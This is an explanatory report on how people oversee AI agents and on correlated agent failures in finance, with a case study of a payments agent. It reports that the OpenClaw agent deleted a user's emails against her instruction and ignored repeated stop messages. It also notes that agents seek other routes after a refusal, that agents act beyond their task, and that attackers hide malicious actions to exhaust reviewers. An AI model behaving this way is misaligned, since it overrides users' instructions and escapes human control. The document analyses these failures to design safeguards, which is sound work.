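| 20 | 70% | 12 | 90% | 63% |
| 40 | 80% | 6 | 70% | 56% |
| 100 | 95% | 2.4 | 40% | 38% |

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. In one version, the reviewer was perfect for the first 25 cases and then got steadily worse. Escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating every action let 57% through. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success.

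Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so a company can't use the simulation to work out how many cases its clerks can handle and has to find out for itself.

### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a clerk who made no mistakes would approve 96% of the cases above.

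*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides better evidence. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. These figures are self-reported, though people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, and the sample wasn't representative.

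Others stop approving individual actions. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users let the coding agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share roughly doubles with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have partly switched from approving actions to monitoring them. That can be reasonable for code, where a programmer can restore an earlier version, but it would suit payments badly.

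*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some cases involved both.

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

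- People who approved every action separately allowed 40% of the seven.
- In a second group, an AI model screened the actions first. It sent all seven to the participants, who allowed 46% of them.
- A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

All three groups reported feeling in control. No real money or private data was at stake, and some people may have welcomed an action such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, nearly half of the excessive actions in the second group went ahead even though the screening model missed none of them, which suggests that better detection alone will not be enough.

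### Deference to automated advice

People are also inclined to trust a machine's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less with the automation than without it. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

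*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did the kind of task they do at work, the bias was much weaker or absent. An experienced accounts clerk may therefore do better than Yan's participants.

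Experienced reviewers can still get bored, though. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. The company should count a clerk's approvals towards the clean record that earns the agent more autonomy only if someone has independently checked a sample of them.

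### Making each approval count

The first remedy is to ask for approval less often. If a hard limit makes an action harmless, nobody needs to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that confining its coding agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, cut permission requests by 84%. If the sandbox is set up incorrectly, the risk remains but is harder to see.

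A second AI model can screen the rest. In Anthropic's version, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because those could mislead it. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the feature is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

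The requests that remain should come with evidence. Many approval screens for coding agents show only a one-line raw command, which may run a script whose contents the user never sees. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. The comparison gave them something specific to check, though the finding doesn't prove that it made them careful. The clerk who reviews payments should see the account numbers to compare, why the software stopped the payment, and whether the bank could recall it.

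Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. The company could plant two bad invoices a day, which the payment service would refuse even if the clerk approved them. If the clerk caught 30 of the 40 planted over 20 working days, the true catch rate would probably be between 59% and 87%. The planted invoices would also raise the share of bad ones from 4% to almost 9%, giving the clerk more reason to look.

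Planted tests are a form of surveillance, and clerks may learn to recognise the planted cases rather than real fraud. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test a break, a different task or more training. They also recommend rotating reviewers and not letting people approve work if they benefit from its approval. A manager with a target for paying invoices on time would therefore be a poor reviewer.

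### Why supervision erodes the skill it needs

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a problem with leaving people to supervise a machine. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, the more the machine does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about its current state. They have to take over only when something unusual happens, which is when they most need that practice and knowledge.

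For example, a clerk who pays suppliers by hand learns which ones always send two invoices for one delivery and which ones change their paperwork every January. After the clerk has spent two years approving the agent's cases instead, that knowledge is out of date, and a new clerk never acquires it. If the agent then fails on a busy day, the staff know how to use the approval screen but can't judge a strange invoice.

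One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission for steps in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but their evidence about agents is still limited. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early research on people who write essays with AI.

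Practice takes so little time that the company needn't wait for better evidence. Clerks would need two hours to process 20 ordinary invoices a day without the agent. This would also give the company a current human error rate to compare with the agent's.

### The inbox that Summer Yue couldn't save from her phone

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she let OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, look through her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, according to her posts as quoted by Willison (2026). Goldman (2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

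Her real inbox was much larger. It filled the model's context, so the software condensed the conversation to make room and dropped her instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting messages. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

It isn't clear how many emails she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails.

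Li and colleagues had warned about this kind of omission. The test inbox was too small to fill the context, so it couldn't have revealed the problem. Yue said she had made a rookie mistake, but she knew far more about agents than most people who will use them, and a more careful instruction could have disappeared the same way.

### Approval that the agent can't forget

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that software enforces from those that exist only as instructions. Yue's checkpoint was only an instruction. If her agent had had permission to read and label messages but not delete them, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm.

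Approval should therefore be a hard limit. For the payments agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent requests a payment, and conventional software records the invoice, the amount and the account number.
2. The software shows the clerk those details next to the company's own records.
3. If the clerk approves, the software issues a permission that covers this one payment and expires at the end of the day.
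4. The payment service checks the permission and refuses the payment if any detail has changed.

If nobody answers, the invoice stays in the queue. An agent that forgets to ask then gets an error message instead of sending money.

A refusal has to be as binding as an approval, because agents typically look for another route when someone denies a request, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out. If the clerk refuses a £4,000 payment, the software should block the whole invoice so that the agent can't pay it in two parts of £2,000. Anthropic's coding agent stops and calls for a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, a rule that would also suit the payments agent.

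Sometimes waiting for approval will cause harm, for instance if a supplier will cut off a factory's gas unless the company pays within the hour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a checkpoint with no exceptions can be unsafe when delay is more harmful than the risk, but that a checkpoint becomes optional under pressure if its exceptions leave no record. The company could let a senior manager override the process, provided that the software records who did so and why.

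### What a stop command has to do

Yue's stop messages reached the agent as more text for the model to interpret. A real stop command has to work even if the model ignores it. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but ending the main program is only part of the job. For the payments agent, the command should do the following:

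1. **Block new actions.** The payment service refuses everything the agent sends. This comes first because it works while the agent is still running.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The software cancels the agent's access to the bank, the mailbox and the company's records, including any keys the agent created or found. If nobody can cancel a 15-minute key early, someone may be able to use it for up to 15 minutes more.
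3. **Halt sub-agents and triggers.** A sub-agent may carry on after the agent that created it has stopped, and the next email could start a fresh copy. Scheduled jobs and waiting messages have to stop too.
4. **Deal with half-finished transactions.** The software asks the bank which recent payments have gone, which are pending and which never arrived. Staff try to recall the suspicious ones. They also record the completed ones, or a clerk may pay the same invoices again.
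5. **Reach the fallback state.** Unpaid invoices go into the clerks' queue in order of due date, and the software keeps the agent's records for the investigation. For equipment, another controller may have to take over before the agent loses its access.

At its normal rate, the payments agent would make about 13 payments worth £7,500 in the three minutes that Yue spent typing. The company should therefore rehearse the command on an ordinary working day and measure the time until the last payment leaves. The drill may also uncover a sub-agent that nobody remembered.

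Anyone who works with the agent should be able to stop it, since a false alarm that lasts an hour delays only about 250 invoices. Far fewer people should be able to restart it, and only after the records match the bank's. Staff also need milder options, such as pausing payments to new accounts while other payments continue, because they may hesitate too long if their only choice is to stop everything.

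### Actions that nobody can take back

Even a perfect stop command can only prevent further actions, not undo earlier ones. Yan points out that human intervention may come too late once an agent is acting by itself. If a fault sends the whole hourly allowance of £200,000 to thieves in the first minute, stopping the agent a minute later saves none of that hour's money. Stopping it also can't retrieve a confidential file that it has already emailed to a stranger.

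Rolling back can also do new damage. If the company restores yesterday's supplier file, it removes the thief's account number but also every genuine change that staff made today. If it reverses a whole batch of payments, honest suppliers lose money they were owed. Staff therefore have to work out which actions were wrong before they reverse anything.

This is a strong argument for approval in advance, but requiring it for every action would remove the benefit of having an agent. Reviewing all 2,000 invoices at six minutes each would take 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time clerks. With one bad invoice in 1,000, the clerks would together do an average of 100 hours of work for each bad one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the similar point that reviewing everything looks like equal scrutiny for every action but leaves less scrutiny for each.

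The load also grows whenever the company adds agents. Ten copies of the payments agent, each with its own 2,000 invoices, would escalate 400 cases a day, which would take five clerks to review. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

So the company should require human approval only for payments that it can't reverse and can't afford to lose, and for cases where the answer is worth the time it takes to ask. If the agent produces more of these cases than the clerks can check properly, the company has to hire more clerks or let the payments wait.

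## When many agents react alike

Delaying a payment is a safe choice for one company, but if a thousand companies delay paying the same supplier on the same day, the supplier may be unable to pay its staff. Suppose 1,000 companies rent the same payments agent, and a new version of its model misclassifies one large supplier's new invoice layout as a forgery. Each agent holds a £6,000 invoice, so each company incurs a late fee and the supplier is short of £6 million.

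This is a correlated failure, and no company could have found it by testing its own agent. Suppose each agent raises a false alarm on one day in 100. If the alarms are independent, about ten of the 1,000 agents stop on a typical day, and suppliers hardly notice. If a shared fault causes all the alarms, all 1,000 agents stop on the same day and none stop on the other 99. Either way, each company sees its own agent raise one false alarm in 100 days.

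### Why a thousand agents can be worth three

Markets can usually cope with individual mistakes because many of them cancel out. How well they cancel depends on how similar they are.

Suppose *N* agents each estimate the value of a bond. Each agent's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. To get the variance of the average error, we add up the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances between agents, then divide by *N*²:

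[*N* *s*² + *N*(*N* − 1) *r* *s*²] / *N*² = *s*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

Adding agents shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a percentage of the standard deviation for a single agent.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 32% |
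| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% |

If one agent's estimate of the value of a £100 bond is typically wrong by £5, the average estimate of 1,000 independent agents is typically wrong by about 16p. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about £2.74, which makes it about as accurate as the average of three or four independent agents. If all 1,000 agents then trade on their estimates, they can push the price to the wrong level.

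Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. He said a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more broadly (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

The formula only covers errors, though. Agents can also cause a collective failure when each of them is right.

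### How caution drains a bank

A hypothetical bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1 billion of its shareholders' capital. It keeps £2 billion in cash and has lent out the other £9 billion. The loans are good, but the bank can't call them in early, and a buyer who knows the bank is desperate for cash will pay only 80p for each pound of loans.

One of the bank's customers has £50,000 above the limit that deposit insurance covers. If the bank fails, she might lose a fifth of that, or £10,000. Moving the money costs her £5 in lost interest, so her agent should move it once the chance of failure exceeds 0.05%. Many other customers have agents with similar rules.

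1. A false rumour raises the apparent chance of failure to 0.1%, and the agents that see it first move £1 billion.
2. News of the withdrawals spreads. The chance of failure now really is higher, so more agents move money, and the bank runs out of cash.
3. To pay out another £4 billion, the bank has to sell £5 billion of loans. The £1 billion loss wipes out its capital.

The bank was sound in the morning but is insolvent after £6 billion of withdrawals. Only the agents that withdrew early protected their customers.

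Each agent most needs to predict what the others will do, so better forecasting doesn't solve this problem. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a bank like this has two stable outcomes, because each customer does best to keep their money in if the others do, and to withdraw first if the others are withdrawing. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent works as its owner intended.

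### Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in a day

People with phones can already empty a bank quickly. On the evening of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, for a total of more than four-fifths of its deposits, but regulators closed it that morning. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual took ten days to withdraw about $17 billion.

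About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. Many were start-ups advised by the same small group of investors, some of whom told them to withdraw. Their decisions were therefore highly correlated, even without shared software.

Agents could make the next bank run faster by removing the time people take to notice the news, decide and log in. Barr said a run could take minutes, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Agents also work at weekends, when regulators have often arranged rescues. For example, regulators guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits on a Sunday evening, before the markets reopened.

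In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) reports that experts think technical hurdles and depositors' inertia will prevent agents from moving everyone's deposits any time soon. One hurdle is that the large American banks ban transfers by outside agents. Inertia is a weaker defence in the long run, because people may adopt agents to avoid thinking about their savings. But most households have less in the bank than the insurance limit, so an agent that understands the rules has no reason to move their money in a panic. It might still move it for a better interest rate, and if many agents did this at once, a bank could lose a lot of cheap funding even without rumours that it was in trouble.

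### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated traders have already shown how programs can amplify each other's actions. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September:

1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company's program began to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to supply 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
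2. High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
3. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, for example, 9% of it rises from 1,800 to 3,600, even if no new buyer has arrived.
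4. The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and shares followed. Many firms' systems stopped trading because prices had moved so much. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny.
5. At 2:45 pm, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the futures began to recover.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. People still disagree about the causes. The futures exchange disputed the role of the large order, and American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the imbalance with fake orders.

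Stopping trading when prices look wrong is a sensible fallback state for one firm, since the data may be faulty and the losses could be large. But each firm that stopped left fewer buyers for everyone else. Regulators therefore have to ask what happens if every agent reaches its fallback state in the same minute, which no single firm's safety test will show.

### What central banks said in November 2026

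The central banks agree that agents could react alike and that few agents yet have the power to do much damage. Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The FPC considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. This fits the finding that 2% of British firms reported broadly autonomous agents. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

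In a survey for the Federal Reserve's November stability report, 87% of respondents named AI as a salient risk, according to Reuters. That figure includes worries about cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in those companies' earnings, so it doesn't measure concern about agents.

The Bank of England warned in its November report that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together. It also reported that, even without agents, many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. Sales by such funds appear to have helped push up French borrowing costs. The correlation between traders is therefore already well above zero, and agents could raise or lower it.

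The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) includes a special feature, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). The review's foreword points to firms' heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers. An outage at one of these providers could stop thousands of agents at once, even if none of them had made a mistake. Using a different model wouldn't protect a firm if that model ran in the same data centre as everyone else's.

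### Do language models follow the herd?

Researchers have started to test this in simulated markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic herding experiment on language models. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset whose value they don't know. Each has a private hint about the value and can see what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their own hint and copy the others.

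The models relied on their own hints more than people had in earlier versions of the experiment, and made more rational decisions. This suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people copying each other. But the models could also herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit and copying others was profitable.

This result is encouraging about imitation, but it provides little evidence about Barr's concern because the experiment gives each trader a separate hint. In a real market, 1,000 agents running on one model might misread the same company report in the same way and all sell, without copying one another. The models' training data may also have included the original experiments, which would make the models look more rational than they would be in an unfamiliar situation.

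Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a more realistic market in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), with an order book, dividends and agents that followed different strategies. The models stuck to their instructions, whether these were to look for undervalued shares, follow trends or quote prices to other traders. The market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira points out that similar instructions could lead to correlated behaviour, so a regulator who knew which models firms used, but not how they were instructed, would be missing important information.

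The most relevant test for central banks is Project Logos, in which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are having language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. According to BIS's outline, *Project Logos*, the researchers will compare these agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, and see whether they amplify a shock. They also plan to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The project is still under way, so it does not yet provide evidence for or against herding.

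Even good results from Logos would carry over only partly to real markets. A simulated fund manager doesn't face lenders' demands for more collateral, which often force real funds to sell. Its competitors don't spend months learning to exploit it, and the AI model behind it may be out of date by the time anyone publishes the results. Simulations are better for comparing designs, such as testing whether giving agents different instructions reduces herding, than for estimating the chance of a crash.

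### How agents could steady a market

Agents might also make crises less likely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that firms could take increasingly correlated positions, but it also accepts that wider use of AI could make markets more efficient. An agent doesn't panic or need to sleep, so if it has estimated a bond's value at £100, it can buy when frightened people sell at £90. If enough agents do this, the price won't fall much further.

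An agent could also remove a customer's reason to join a bank run long before one starts, by spreading her savings over several banks so that all her savings are insured. It could then ignore rumours about any one bank. It could check a rumour against the bank's published accounts too, though a run can ruin a bank whose accounts were fine.

This depends on what people tell their agents to do and what limits they set. An agent told to buy cheap bonds but also to cut its losses at 5% will stop buying and start selling once it has lost that much. If thousands of agents have the same limit, the buyers will become sellers at the same price. The argument for steadier markets is therefore strongest when agents have different limits, different time horizons and no borrowed money.

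### What each remedy costs

The main remedies make agents less alike, slow them down, or help people find a shared fault before it spreads.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models | Makes errors less correlated | Some firms use a model that is worse for them | Stop a run in which every agent is right |
| Trading halts | Give people time to check and buyers time to return | Investors can't sell or protect themselves | Correct a fault that is still there when trading resumes |
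| Withdrawal frictions | Give a bank time to raise cash | Customers wait for their own money | Save a bank that is already insolvent |
| Shared incident reports | Warn other firms that use the same model | Staff time, embarrassment and possible leaks to attackers | Help with the first failure |
| The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices | Improve control within each firm | Mostly staff time | Make firms differ from each other |

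#### Varied models

Using different models could reduce the group's error. Suppose half of the 1,000 bond-trading agents switch to a second model whose errors are unrelated to the first model's. If the correlation within each half stays at 0.3, the formula gives a typical group error of 39% of one agent's error, down from 55%. Even if the second model's errors are 20% larger than the first's, the group's error falls to about 43%.

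But a firm that switches to a worse model bears all of the disadvantages and gets only a small part of the benefit. Regulators might have to require variety or charge for concentration, and either would raise costs for firms that had picked the best model for good reasons. The assumption that different models' errors are unrelated is also optimistic. In the coding experiment described earlier, models from three different companies often agreed on predictions that turned out to be wrong. Regulators would have to measure how often models fail together, not just count the brands in use.

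#### Trading halts

After the flash crash, American regulators tightened the rules on trading halts. Share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading was halted four times under these rules in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A halt can also make a fall worse, because traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the authorities then suspended the system. Agents that know the threshold could sell ahead of it faster than people did.

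Breeden suggests that markets might need similar guardrails for AI, including kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. If agents share a fault, what happens during the pause matters more than its length, because the same models will probably sell again if they restart with the same information. An exchange could require a person at each firm to confirm that its agent should resume, though small firms may have nobody available at short notice.

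#### Withdrawal frictions

A bank could delay large transfers that an agent starts, or ask the customer to approve each one. Barr's proposed safeguards include explicit consent for specific operations and technical limits on what agents can do. These measures would also prevent some theft.

Limits and delays on withdrawals can each cause problems. Suppose the hypothetical bank lets agents withdraw at most £500 million a day in total. Its £2 billion in cash would last four days if only agents were withdrawing, but every agent would race to withdraw before the daily limit was reached. Delaying each large transfer by a day avoids that race, because being first no longer guarantees payment that day, but a company with wages due tomorrow can't get its money in time. Customers who hear that a bank is about to impose delays may also withdraw their money sooner.

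The extra day helps only if the bank has prepared for it. Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in the year before it failed. Banks can arrange in advance to borrow against their loans. They lose some flexibility by doing so, but no customer has to wait.

#### Shared incident reports

When firms share a model, a failure at one is an early warning for the rest. If the first of the 1,000 companies to notice the held £6,000 invoice had told the agent's vendor, the vendor could have restored the old version within hours. But the company needs a reason to report, and may worry about lawsuits or its reputation. A confidential reporting channel reduces both risks.

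If a vendor immediately published everything it knew about a fault, a thousand firms might switch off their agents at once. The vendor should therefore say which tasks the fault affects, so that firms can pause those and keep the others running.

#### The 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, finished its list of practices for AI in October 2026. The FSB's presentation of the draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes four practices on governance across an organisation and eight on managing AI systems from development to use, including testing and incident management. The FSB wrote them mainly for boards and senior managers and doesn't intend them as an international standard. However, the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors and advises institutions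 to keep a central inventory of their AI (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

Every bank in a country could follow all 12 practices and still use the same model, because the practices are about running one institution well. Supervisors could detect this by collecting the inventories. If they found that 60 of 100 banks used one model to manage their cash, they could test that model under stress and ask some of the banks to prepare an alternative. Collecting the inventories would cost far less than requiring banks to use different models, and would show whether such a requirement was worthwhile.

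### What one company can do

A company can't control whether other firms' agents react alike, but it can easily avoid adding to the correlation. While a new version of its payments model is still in shadow mode, the company can compare that version's decisions with the current version's for each supplier. If the new version would hold far more of a supplier's invoices than the current one does, a clerk should phone the supplier and ask whether other customers are already holding its invoices.

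The company also needs about £6 million for a week's payments, far more than deposit insurance covers. It can split this between two banks now, while nobody is worried about either. It will have to reconcile two accounts instead of one, but if one bank fails or freezes transfers, the other will still hold enough to pay suppliers for two or three days.
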